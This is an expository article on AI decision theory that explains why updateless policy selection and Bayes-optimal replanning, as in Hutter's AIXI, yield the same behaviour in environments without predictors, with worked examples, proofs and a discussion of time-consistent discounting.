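# Why updateless and Bayes-optimal policies coincide for AIXI-style agents without predictors

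## What are AIXI, Bayes-optimal policies and updateless choice?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The agent acts in an unknown world, considers every computable hypothesis about that world, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, proposed it as a definition of the problem AI research is trying to solve, assuming unlimited computing power. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how incomputable it is. It is useful because people can prove things about it.

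Updateless decision theory came out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong in 2009. An agent following it chooses a complete plan using its initial beliefs, then carries the plan out. AIXI instead revises its beliefs after every observation and plans again from the revised ones. Whether the two approaches ever lead to different behaviour depends on what the agent's environment can respond to.

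### The agent and its environment

The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, a, and the environment returns a percept, e, made up of an observation and a numerical reward, r. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over its lifetime, which for now is a fixed number of cycles. Total reward is the right target because good actions often bring reward only in later cycles. In Hutter's example, each cycle is a chess move and the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it wins a game. An agent that considered only the reward from its next move would play very badly.

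A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. This includes histories that never occur, even those that the policy's own earlier actions rule out.

Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two computers that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, where the environment reads them, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. So the environment receives only the agent's actions and has no access to the program that produced them.

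This is an action-only environment: its next percept depends on the history and the latest action, and on nothing else about the agent. Formally, an environment ν supplies a probability for each next percept, given the history and the action just taken. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole run of percepts:

ν(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

and likewise for longer runs. The double bar separates what the environment produces from what somebody feeds into it. For any fixed way of choosing actions, the probabilities of all the percept sequences add up to one. The environment assigns no probability to the actions themselves. They are inputs.

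An action can be treated as an event or as an input. Suppose it rains on 30% of mornings, and a woman looks out of the window and then takes an umbrella if and only if it is raining. A neighbour who sees the umbrella can infer the rain, so the neighbour's probability of rain rises from 0.3 to 1. The neighbour is treating the umbrella as an event, which has causes and is therefore evidence about them. An action-only environment ν treats taking the umbrella as an input, so ν(rain ‖ look, take umbrella) is still 0.3. This is the probability of rain supposing that someone feeds in those two actions, for whatever reason, and a later input cannot change the probability of an earlier percept. Hutter formally requires this and calls distributions that meet the requirement "chronological".

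An agent's policy and its environment together determine how likely each history is. In the current notation, which Kim and Lee (2026) use in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, that probability splits into two factors:

probability of a history = (π's probabilities for the actions in it) × ν(percepts ‖ actions)

The policy appears only in the first factor. If two policies act alike along some history but differently everywhere else, the second factor for that history is the same for both, because the environment responds only to the actions taken.

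In a policy-dependent environment, percepts or rewards also depend on what the agent would do at histories other than the actual one. The standard example contains a predictor, meaning anything in the environment that responds to a forecast or simulation of the agent. Hutter did not think the restriction to inputs and outputs lost much, writing in 2003 that "Most, if not all environments are of this type". That seems right for chess, driving or drug trials, but the "if not all" is more doubtful.

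### The mixture and the universal prior

If the agent knew its environment, choosing well would be a matter of calculation alone. It would work out the expected total reward of each policy and follow the best. But the agent does not know, so it starts with a class of environments it considers possible and gives each one a positive weight w(ν), with the weights summing to at most one. The mixture, ξ, is the weighted average:

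ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts ‖ actions), summed over all environments ν in the class

For AIXI, the class contains every computable environment, and the weights come from program length. Hutter gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2 to the power −ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 20-bit program roughly a millionth. This weighting, the universal prior, is a version of Occam's razor. It is universal in the sense that every computable environment gets a positive weight. The weights are partly arbitrary, since a program's length depends on the programming language.

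The mixture ξ can be defined using programs that read actions and print percepts. The probability ξ assigns to a sequence of percepts, given the actions, is the total weight of the programs that print exactly those percepts when fed those actions. Learning needs no separate mechanism, because as the history grows, programs whose output doesn't match it drop out of the sum. Belief is then divided among the remaining programs in proportion to their starting weights.

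For environments that involve chance, the same thing happens by degrees, through Bayes' rule:

w(ν | history) = w(ν) · ν(percepts ‖ actions) / ξ(percepts ‖ actions)

The agent's policy doesn't appear in this formula because its action probabilities would multiply the numerator and denominator equally, and so cancel. An AIXI agent therefore learns from the results of its actions but never from the fact that it took them, unlike in the example of the neighbour with the umbrella, where the action itself is evidence.

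A weighted average of action-only environments is itself an action-only environment. The agent can therefore treat ξ as a single known environment with some randomness. The calculations are the same even though much of this "randomness" is really the agent's ignorance. Hutter points out that any probability distribution over environments can be read as describing either randomness or ignorance.

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected total reward under the mixture. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for the universal prior, and Kim and Lee define it as the optimal policy in the environment ξ. "AIXI-style" agents are Bayes-optimal for a mixture that uses a different class of environments or different weights.

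"Optimal" here means optimal relative to ξ, which does not guarantee success in the actual world. Hutter shows that if the true environment is computable, ξ's predictions converge to those of the true environment along the history the agent experiences. The agent can still be wrong about courses of action it never tried, and Hutter notes that convergence of beliefs does not by itself bring convergence of behaviour. Leike shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. None of this affects the comparison with updateless choice, since both sides start from the same ξ, but it does mean that the two procedures can agree perfectly and both do badly.

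### How AIXI chooses

Suppose the agent lives for two cycles. AIXI's first action is the a₁ that attains the outer maximum in

max_a₁ Σ_e₁ max_a₂ Σ_e₂ (r₁ + r₂) · ξ(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂)

The expression alternates between maximising over actions, which the agent controls, and averaging over percepts, which it doesn't. Because the maximum over a₂ is inside the sum over e₁, the second action can depend on the first percept. If both maxima came before the sums, the agent would have to choose a fixed pair of actions before seeing any percept. For a longer life the pattern continues, with one maximum and one sum for each cycle.

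Suppose a box has two buttons, and the only percept is a reward of 1 or 0. In one possible world, the left button always gives 1 and the right button always gives 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The program for the second world is one bit longer, so it has half the weight. If we ignore all other programs and rescale the weights to sum to 1, the first world has weight 2/3 and the second has weight 1/3.

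If the agent presses left first, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3. Its best second press is then left, which brings the total to 2, whereas right would leave it at 1. This branch contributes 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. With probability 1/3 the first reward is 0. The best second press is then right, which brings the total to 1, so this branch contributes 1/3. Pressing left first therefore has an expected total reward of 5/3. The same calculation for pressing right first gives 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so AIXI presses left.

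After the percept arrives, AIXI computes a new maximum with the actual history held fixed. If the reward was 0, the weight on "left pays" is now zero, and only the other world affects the calculation. This is updating evaluation, in which the agent scores its remaining options at each history by expected reward, under beliefs conditioned on that history. The formula contains no record of the plan AIXI made at the first cycle, so that plan does not constrain its choice at the second.

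### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory, though not yet under that name, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and must return some output Y. Dai proposes working out the consequences of each possible output by treating the world as a program that calls S, perhaps in several places, and tracing how the choice of output would change the program's run. If S is unsure which program is the real one, it weighs several.

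Dai's proposal differs from ordinary Bayesian decision-making because S does not update on its input X. An ordinary Bayesian who receives X first discards the possible worlds that X contradicts and rescales the probabilities of the rest. S keeps every world at its original probability, because a world in which S never receives X may still matter if the choice made on X affects it in some other way, for instance because something there simulates S. If the choice does not affect that world, the world's contribution is the same for every output and does not affect the comparison.

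This first version still looked for the best output for the one input it had received. Dai found a flaw in that approach and fixed it in February 2010. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the flaw with an example in which someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that optimises each answer separately may choose $10 on heads because it expects to choose $10 on tails, while one that optimises both answers together chooses $20 whichever way the coin lands.

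*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes the repaired version, which chooses whole policies. Before any input arrives, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one, f. When it receives an input X, it returns f(X). As long as it remembers f, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

In AIXI's setting, the inputs in McAllister's definition are histories, the mappings from inputs to outputs are policies, and utility is total reward. The definition also needs a probability for each way the world might go if the agent implements a given mapping. Specifying these probabilities is generally the hard part, and Dai leaves it to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" that would determine what else in the world depends on the algorithm's output. When every environment is action-only, a policy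 affects the world only through its actions, and the mixture supplies the probabilities without any such intuition. Updateless evaluation then means scoring whole policies by expected reward under the prior, before any observation, and following the best one.

People easily misread the name. An agent that does not update sounds like one that pays no attention to what it sees, and such an agent would obviously be hopeless. But a policy is a function of the history, so attention to observations is built into the thing the agent is choosing. Take the two buttons again. These are all the ways of behaving over two cycles, with their totals in each world and their expected totals under the prior:

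| First press | After a reward of 1 | After a reward of 0 | Total if left pays | Total if right pays | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |
| left | left | right | 2 | 1 | 5/3 |
| left | right | left | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| left | right | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right | right | right | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| right | right | left | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| right | left | left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
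| right | left | right | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The best policy, shown in the second row, is to press left, then press left again after a reward or switch after none. An updateless agent chooses this policy before observing anything, and then behaves exactly like an agent that learns. The best policy that ignores the first reward scores 4/3.

Dai's own post has an example to the same effect. Five red and five white balls are drawn one by one from an urn, and before each draw the algorithm must give a probability that the next ball is red, with a logarithmic score for accuracy. The function with the best average score over all possible orders returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. If the first two balls are red, the first three predictions are 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8. A Bayesian would get the same numbers by conditioning on each draw, while the updateless algorithm gets them by choosing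 the best-scoring function in advance.

Updating and updateless agents both use their observations, but they compare options across different sets of possible worlds. An updating agent that has just seen a reward of 0 compares its next actions only across worlds that fit that reward. An updateless agent chose its policy before the reward came, by comparing policies across every world in the prior, including those the reward has since ruled out.

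The plan an agent judges best at the start can differ from the one it judges best later. Decision theorists call a plan dynamically consistent if it is judged best at the start and at every later point it can reach. In an example from LessWrong, some people value $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, yet clearly prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. After the year passes, they no longer prefer to wait. If they could have committed themselves at the start, they would have committed to a choice they no longer want to make. This inconsistency comes from how they discount the future. Updating can also cause inconsistency when a predictor rewards or punishes the agent in one possible world for what it would do in another.

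In the two-button box, AIXI never departs from the plan it would have made at the start. After a reward of 0, its fresh calculation picks the right button, as the best policy in the table prescribes. This needs explaining, because AIXI looks exposed to the second kind of trouble. At every step it conditions on its history, drops the worlds that the history contradicts, and optimises for the ones that remain. A plan made at the start takes all of those worlds into account, so it might in principle include a loss at one history for the sake of a larger gain at another. An agent that has reached the losing history, and no longer gives any weight to the other, would seem to have a reason to abandon the plan.

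## Why does planning once give the same policy as replanning after every observation?

In an action-only environment, each branch of the future adds its own amount to a plan's score, and only the agent's actions on that branch can change that amount. A plan therefore cannot gain on one branch by accepting a loss on another, so the plan with the highest score at the start must do as well as possible on every branch it can reach. An agent that recalculates on one of those branches has no reason to abandon the plan.

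### A bet with an optional look

Suppose an agent must bet on which of two hypotheses, A or B, is true. Its prior gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4, and a correct bet pays 10. The agent can bet immediately or first pay 1 to look at a light. The light is green with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true, and is otherwise red.

Betting on A without looking has an expected reward of 6, and betting on B without looking has 4. If the agent looks, it has four contingent plans:

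| Bet after green | Bet after red | Expected winnings from green | Expected winnings from red | Total after paying 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4.8 | 1.2 | 5 |
| B | B | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| A | B | 4.8 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| B | A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The 4.8 is the prize of 10 times the 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance that A is true and the light is green. The other entries are calculated the same way. An updateless agent compares all these totals before it sees anything and picks the plan worth 6.6, which is to look, then bet on A after green and on B after red.

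After an updating agent looks and sees green, it conditions on that observation. Green had a total probability of 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6, so A now has probability 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. A bet on A is worth 8 and a bet on B is worth 2. After red, A has probability 0.12/0.4 = 0.3, so a bet on A is worth 3 and a bet on B is worth 7. The agent therefore bets on A after green and on B after red, as the updateless agent planned. It can foresee these bets when it decides whether to look, so it values looking at −1 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.6. It looks, because betting without looking is worth at most 6.

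The table also shows why the two had to agree. Changing the bet after red from B to A lowers a plan's total by 1.6, whatever the plan does after green (from 6.6 to 5, or from 3 to 1.4). For an agent that has already seen red, the same change is a loss of 7 − 3 = 4. The updateless agent's loss is this loss multiplied by the probability of red, 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Because that probability is positive, both agents rank the two bets the same way.

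### What a policy can and cannot change

The general proof starts from the rule that a history's probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and ν(percepts ‖ actions). Writing the second factor as a product of separate percept probabilities adds no assumption. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that a function has this form exactly when it meets Hutter's chronological condition on environments.

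The policy's factor is the same for every ν, so it cancels out of the posterior weights. Leike uses this to prove that a policy's value under the mixture, at any history h, is a weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

V_ξ(π | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V_ν(π | h)

Here V(π | h) is the expected reward still to come if the agent follows π from h, and w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of ν. In the betting example, an agent that has seen green gives A a probability of 0.8 whether it looked on purpose or by mistake, so it can use the same beliefs to compare all its options at that point.

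Now take any cycle t and write P(h) for the probability, under ξ, that policy π leads to history h. The policy's expected total reward, seen from the start, is

(expected reward before cycle t) + Σ P(h) · V(π | h)

where the sum runs over all histories of t − 1 cycles. With t = 2, this is the calculation −1 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 from the example.

Suppose somebody edits the policy at one history h, and perhaps at later histories that continue h, but leaves it alone everywhere else. The reward from before cycle t stays the same. So does P(h), because it is a product of action probabilities from earlier cycles and percept probabilities from an environment that responds only to actions. The terms for other histories of the same length also stay the same, since no continuation of h is a continuation of any of them. Only V(π | h) can move, which gives

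change in value from the start = P(h) × change in value at h

In a policy-dependent environment this equation can fail, because something on one branch may respond to what the agent would do on another.

If P(h) is positive, an edit raises the policy's score from the start if and only if it raises the expected reward at h. So if a policy has the best possible score from the start, replanning can't improve it at any history it can reach. This property is called dynamic consistency, and it is half of the result.

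Unlike an updating agent, an updateless agent keeps counting the worlds that the history has ruled out, which seemed like a reason for their policies to differ. A formulation by Hutter makes the role of these worlds easy to see. It replaces one environment involving chance with many weighted deterministic environments. The betting problem becomes four deterministic worlds: A with a green light (weight 0.48), B with green (0.12), A with red (0.12) and B with red (0.28).

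Seeing red rules out the two green worlds. The agent never makes its bet after red in those worlds, so they contribute the same amount to expected value whichever bet it would have made. If the plan is to bet on A after green, they contribute 4.8. The updateless agent includes this 4.8 in the value of both options, while the updating agent leaves it out. The updating agent also divides by the total weight of the remaining worlds. When Hutter defines AIXI in this form, he omits the division because the divisor is the same for every policy.

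### Working backwards from the last cycle

Conversely, the policy an agent follows by replanning is also the best one as judged from the start. Showing this takes more care because successive decisions on one branch affect each other, even though separate branches don't.

An agent that improves its policy one decision at a time can get stuck at an expected score of 6 when 6.6 is available. Looking before betting gives 6.6 if the agent then bets sensibly, but only 1.4 if it bets the wrong way round. The agent gets stuck if it starts with a policy of betting on A immediately, which gives 6, and of betting the wrong way round if it ever looks. Changing only the first decision, so that it looks, would lower its expected score to 1.4. Correcting only the later bets would add nothing, because it never looks.

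The way out is to settle the last decisions first. Let V*(h) be the highest expected reward still available at history h. After the final cycle it is 0. At any earlier history,

V*(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V*(hae)]

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e, r is the reward in e, and hae is the history after one more action and percept. This is a form of the Bellman equation, which is standard in the theory of sequential decisions.

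No policy can do better than V* at any history. At the last decision, V* is the expected reward of the best single action, and a policy that mixes several actions gets an average of their expected rewards, which cannot exceed the largest. One cycle earlier, the value of each action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected reward from the next history onward, which is at most V* at that history. The action's value is therefore at most the sum in the equation, and again no mixture of actions can beat the best one. Repeating this step back to the first cycle shows that no policy's expected total reward exceeds V* at the start.

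A policy that takes a maximising action at every history reaches that upper bound, and replanning produces the same policy. When AIXI arrives at h, it computes V* for h and every history that could follow, using the same ξ and the same remaining cycles as in its original calculation. It already computed these values as the inner maxima of that calculation, so they do not change.

This also explains why people use the step-by-step method. An agent with two actions, two possible percepts and a life of ten cycles might have to act at any of 349,525 histories, so it has 2^349,525 deterministic policies, too many to score one by one. Working backwards compares the two actions once at each history and finds a policy that scores as high as any of them.

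### Hutter's statement and proof

Hutter first states the result for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment. He defines the best agent as the one whose policy maximises expected total reward over the whole lifetime. He then describes an agent that, in every cycle, finds the best policy consistent with the history so far and takes that policy's next action. For a constant lifetime m, he says, the replanning agent's behaviour "coincides" with the policy chosen at the start. He adds that, at each point along the way, the optimal policy's expected future reward given the history is at least as high as that of any other policy consistent with that history. He restricts the result to a constant lifetime because an agent whose planning horizon moves can change its plans.

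In that paper, Hutter says only that "one can show" this. His earlier paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proves a closely related step, that choosing the best whole policy at a given history leads to the same action as alternating between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts. Hutter writes out the proof only for the second cycle of a three-cycle life, and says that the general case works the same way in messier notation.

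At that point, a whole policy consists of the second action plus a function, f, that gives a third action for each percept the agent might see in between. Write g(x, y) for the expected reward contributed by percept x if the agent responds to it with action y. Hutter's proof turns on swapping the maximum and the sum:

max over f of Σ g(x, f(x)) = Σ max over y of g(x, y)

with both sums running over the percepts x. The left side tries out complete functions. The right side takes each percept on its own and picks the best response to it. They are equal because the agent can choose its response to each percept freely, so the best function is just the collection of best responses. In the betting example, the left side compares the four rows of the table, and the right side picks the larger of 4.8 and 1.2, then the larger of 2.8 and 1.2. With three actions and ten percepts, there would be 59,049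 functions on the left but only 30 contributions to look at on the right.

The swap is valid because the contribution of percept x depends on f only through f(x). If that contribution also depended on how the agent would respond to a percept it did not receive, we could not maximise each contribution separately.

AIXI doesn't know its environment's probabilities, so it uses ξ instead. The argument still holds because ξ is itself action-only. Hutter says that the equivalence of his two formulations holds for every chronological semimeasure, "especially for ξ". (A semimeasure is like a probability distribution except that its probabilities may sum to less than one.) Some of the literature defines AIXI in the updateless form. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) lists policies and environments, records the reward each policy would get in each environment, weights the environments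 by prior probability, and defines AIXI as the agent that picks the policy with the highest weighted total. The two-button table used the same method with eight policies and two worlds.

ξ's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one, because some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that in such cases Hutter's unrolled formula, with all the rewards added up at the end, does not maximise expected reward. The formula multiplies the total reward by the probability of a complete sequence of percepts, so it leaves out any rewards the agent received before the percepts stopped early.

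With this formula, planning once and replanning can disagree. Suppose an agent is certain to get a reward of 1 in the first of two cycles. In the second, a safe action gives a certain 0.4, while a risky action gives 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise the percepts stop. At the start, the formula gives the safe action 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the risky action 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, so the agent plans to take the safe action. When it replans in the second cycle, only future reward counts, so the safe action is worth 0.4 and the risky action 0.5, and the agent chooses the risky one.

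The recursive definition of V* avoids this because it counts each reward when it arrives. At the start, the risky action is worth 1.5 and the alternative 1.4. Later they are worth 0.5 and 0.4, so the agent plans to take the risk and then takes it. Leike calls the change from the unrolled formula to the recursive one a minor technical correction. That seems fair, though without it the two evaluations would not agree exactly for AIXI itself.

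### Cohen's exchange with Wei Dai

Michael Cohen made the same point informally in an online exchange with Wei Dai about BoMAI, a proposed agent that maximises its reward within one episode at a time. Dai suggested that BoMAI is updateless within an episode, because it finds the optimal policy at the beginning and uses it throughout. Cohen agreed that "updateless" was a reasonable word, but not in the sense Dai had given it in decision theory.

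BoMAI assumes that its choice of policy affects the world only through the actions it takes. Under that assumption, Cohen said, planning all at once and planning as one goes are isomorphic. The policy chosen at the start specifies what to do in every situation the agent might reach during the episode, and the agent would do the same calculation if it waited until it got there. Dai's updateless agent instead allows for the possibility that somebody else will simulate it and respond to the policy itself. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance is therefore updateless in Dai's sense only if it also allows for effects of the policy that don't pass through its actions.

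Cohen then drew a further conclusion, warning that he hadn't thought about it before and could easily be wrong. He identified BoMAI's calculation with causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action whose effects it expects to be best. He inferred that causal decision theory is reflectively stable if a policy affects the world only through the actions it produces. This means that an agent using it would not want to switch to a different way of making decisions.

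The proof supports him, at least for an agent with a fixed lifetime and fixed rewards. Such an agent would gain nothing from a device that committed it to a policy at the start, because no policy does better than the one it would follow anyway. In the betting example, paying 0.01 to lock in the plan "A after green, B after red" would lower the expected total from 6.6 to 6.59. A different decision procedure that produced the same actions couldn't earn more either, because rewards in an action-only environment don't depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

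### Ties, unreached histories and near misses

The two evaluations agree on the highest expected total reward. They also agree at every history the chosen policy can reach, because, as Leike notes, a policy with the best value at the start takes optimal actions at all such histories. This doesn't mean that an updateless agent and an updating agent will always do the same thing.

The two agents may break ties differently. If looking cost 1.6 instead of 1, the best plan that involves looking would be worth 6, the same as betting on A immediately. One agent might look and the other might not, and neither would be making a mistake. Hutter suggests settling ties by taking the first option in a fixed order, while Leike says any method will do, including choosing at random.

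An agent can even break a tie one way when it plans and another way when it acts without losing any value, because the tied options have the same value at that history and the choice between them doesn't affect any other branch. This is not true of the coin-flip example that exposed the flaw in Dai's first proposal, where $10 on both sides and $20 on both sides were each consistent answers, but an agent that mixed them got nothing.

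The agents can also differ at histories they never reach. Suppose looking lowers the score by 2. The best plan that involves looking is then worth 5.6, so the agent should bet on A immediately, which is worth 6. Evaluated from the start, a policy of betting on A immediately but betting on B after a green light also scores 6, because it has zero probability of reaching the green light. Updateless evaluation therefore permits this policy, but updating evaluation requires a bet on A after the green light, where A is worth 8 and B is worth 2.

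Leike's definition of an optimal policy requires the best value at every history, reachable or not, which is stricter than requiring the best score at the start. The difference doesn't matter for an agent that always carries out its policy, but it could matter for one that sometimes takes a different action by mistake. The natural fix is to include these mistakes in the model. Every history that a mistake could lead to then has a positive probability, so a policy that chooses bad actions there gets a lower score.

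For AIXI, the only unreached histories are those that the agent's own choices rule out. The universal prior gives every finite sequence of percepts a positive probability, because some program prints it. So AIXI never has to condition on percepts to which it gave zero probability.

The agreement is also less robust if a policy is only nearly optimal. Exact optimality carries over in both directions between the start and later histories, but Leike points out that a policy within some small amount ε of the best value at the start need not be within ε of the best later on. By the equation for edits, a policy that gives up 5 units of reward at a history with probability 0.01 loses only 0.05 from its value at the start. Someone who accepted any policy within 0.1 of the maximum would accept this one, even though an agent that reached the rare history would lose 5 units by following it. A policy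 that is within ε of the best at every history is also within ε at the start.

### A more general theorem about conditioning

Philosophers use the same reasoning to argue for conditioning, which means updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. They usually trace the theorem to Brown's *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* (1976). Pettigrew's short lecture notes, *Bayesian epistemology III* (2012), lay it out in full.

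An agent is about to learn which one of several mutually exclusive and exhaustive propositions is true. It will then choose an act, whose utility depends on which possible world is actual. An updating rule specifies the probabilities the agent adopts after learning each proposition, and the agent then picks the act with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. Before learning anything, the agent can score each rule by the expected utility, under its prior, of the acts the rule would lead it to choose. The theorem is that no rule scores higher than conditioning.

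The proof is short. Once the agent has learned E, the conditional probability of each world in E is its prior probability divided by the prior probability of E. The divisor is the same for every world in E, so the act that is best under the conditional probabilities is also best under the prior restricted to E. Summing over all the propositions the agent might learn gives the result. In the AIXI proof, P(h) takes the place of the probability of E.

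For the theorem to apply, the agent's acts must not affect the states it assigns probabilities to. AIXI meets this condition because the relevant states are environments, which are programs that produce percepts. Pressing a button changes the next percept, but not the program that produces it. In Hutter's deterministic formulation, the policy and the program together determine the reward, just as the act and the world together determine the utility.

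Brown's theorem is more general than the AIXI result in that it doesn't require rewards that arrive cycle by cycle or any particular kind of prior. But it covers only a single decision, made after evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. AIXI makes many decisions, and the earlier ones determine what evidence it gets later, so the AIXI proof also needs the backward induction.

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, credits the theorem to Leonard Savage and I. J. Good as well as Brown, and states it in two parts. First, all conditioning agents with the same prior score equally well, however they break ties. Second, any other rule that always gives a single definite response to the evidence does worse in at least some decision problems, though not necessarily in all.

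In the betting example, suppose an agent reacts too weakly to a red light. If it lowers its probability for A only from 0.6 to 0.55, it bets on A after red and scores 5. If it lowers the probability to 0.45, still well above the correct 0.3, it bets on B and scores the full 6.6. This smaller error would lower its score only if the odds were different.

Pettigrew also explicitly assumes that the agent learns its evidence with certainty, that the things it might learn are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and that it has a prior opinion about each of them. AIXI meets all three assumptions by construction, because it records its percepts perfectly, it gets exactly one per cycle, and ξ assigns a probability to each possible percept.

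Ignoring the evidence is one of the updating rules that the theorem compares with conditioning, so the theorem also implies that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, as judged by its prior. In the example, looking for free would be worth 7.6, compared with 6 for betting without looking. This is presumably why *The Pragmatic Vindication of Conditionalization*, a dissertation that retrieves and extends Brown's result, calls it a value-of-information theorem. The second half of the dissertation catalogues situations in which an agent would not want to condition.

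The theorem ranks updating rules by their expected utility under the prior, before any evidence is in, which is an updateless standard. The usual practical argument for updating therefore shows that updating does best by the updateless agent's own standard. In a situation that violates the theorem's assumptions, not updating could do better by that same standard.

Pettigrew also sees a gap between planning to condition, which the theorem supports, and actually conditioning. Closing it takes extra premises, for instance that a rational agent must follow through on its plans. Some philosophers reject these premises, and Pettigrew has argued against the one about following through. The dispute has little practical effect for an AIXI-style agent in an action-only environment, because the agent gets the same expected total reward whether it conditions and replans or keeps its prior and sticks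 to its plan.

*Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) generalizes Brown's theorem. Brown's result covers only agents that are sure, for each thing they might learn, what their new probabilities would be. An AIXI agent is sure of this, but somebody about to take a mind-altering drug may not be. Maher's version instead requires, among other things, that the choice between ways of forming beliefs have no causal influence on the relevant states and not be evidence for anything it has no tendency to cause. The choice must also affect expected utility only by changing which later choices look best.

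Maher gives an example in which the last condition fails. A superior being grants eternal bliss to all and only those who are certain that pigs can fly, and a drug can produce this certainty. Taking the drug is rational, even though it leads to beliefs that conditioning would never have produced. The being rewards the state of mind itself, regardless of what the person does with it. Hutter's model excludes such a being because the environment can't read the agent's work tape.

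## What else must hold besides the absence of predictors?

An action-only environment keeps the branches of a plan separate, but the proof also requires the agent to judge each branch by the same standard throughout its life. In the equation for edits (change in value from the start = P(h) × change in value at h), "value at h" must mean the same thing when the agent plans at the start as when it reaches h. Several ordinary features of an agent can violate this condition, even if nothing in the environment predicts the agent.

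### Stable weights on future rewards

Suppose an agent can take a prize once, and taking it in cycle t gives a reward of t. The agent always maximises its reward over the current cycle and the next. In cycle 1 it can have 1 now or 2 in the next cycle, so it plans to wait one cycle and then take the prize. In cycle 2 it can have 2 now or 3 in the next cycle, so it waits again. The same thing happens in every later cycle, so it never takes the prize. The plan it made in cycle 1 would have earned 2, but because it replans every cycle, it earns nothing.

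The proof fails here at the step where the agent reuses its earlier calculations. In cycle 2, the agent counts a possible reward in cycle 3 that it ignored at the start, so V* at that history differs from the value it calculated in advance. A fixed lifetime removes the problem. An agent that lives for ten cycles plans from the start to take the prize in cycle 10, and it follows that plan because waiting longer would earn nothing.

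*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses an example of this kind to argue against moving horizons. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) has a version in which the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, so the problem doesn't depend on the prize growing without limit. The second paper also notes that game-playing programs often search to a constant depth and seldom suffer much from it, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

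They also give the general condition. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent, in cycle k, puts on a reward in cycle t. The agent's plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for every t from k onward

The later weights must be proportional to the original ones. This is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policy scores highest. It is also necessary, as a choice between a reward in cycle 5 and another in cycle 8 shows. If the ratio between the weights on those cycles changes over time, then for some pair of rewards the agent will prefer one at the start and the other later.

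Here are the weights that four kinds of agent put on rewards in cycles 3 and 4:

| Weighting | Seen from cycle 1 | Seen from cycle 3 | Proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of ten cycles | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | yes |
| Geometric, 0.9 per cycle of delay | 0.81 and 0.729 | 1 and 0.9 | yes |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + delay) | 1/3 and 1/4 | 1 and 1/2 | no |
| Current cycle and the next only | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | no |

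Under geometric discounting, each cycle of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor, here 0.9, so a reward in cycle 4 always has 0.9 times the weight of one in cycle 3. Under hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to model human impatience, this ratio changes as the cycles get closer. Suppose a hyperbolic agent can have 10 in cycle 3 or 15 in cycle 4. In cycle 1 it values these at 3.33 and 3.75, so it plans to wait. In cycle 3 it values them at 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10.

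If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent kind. But the weights can also depend on the date. In Hutter's example, cycle t gets a weight of roughly 1/t², fixed at the start. At cycle k, about half of the remaining weight falls on the next k cycles, so the agent becomes more farsighted as it ages without changing its plan.

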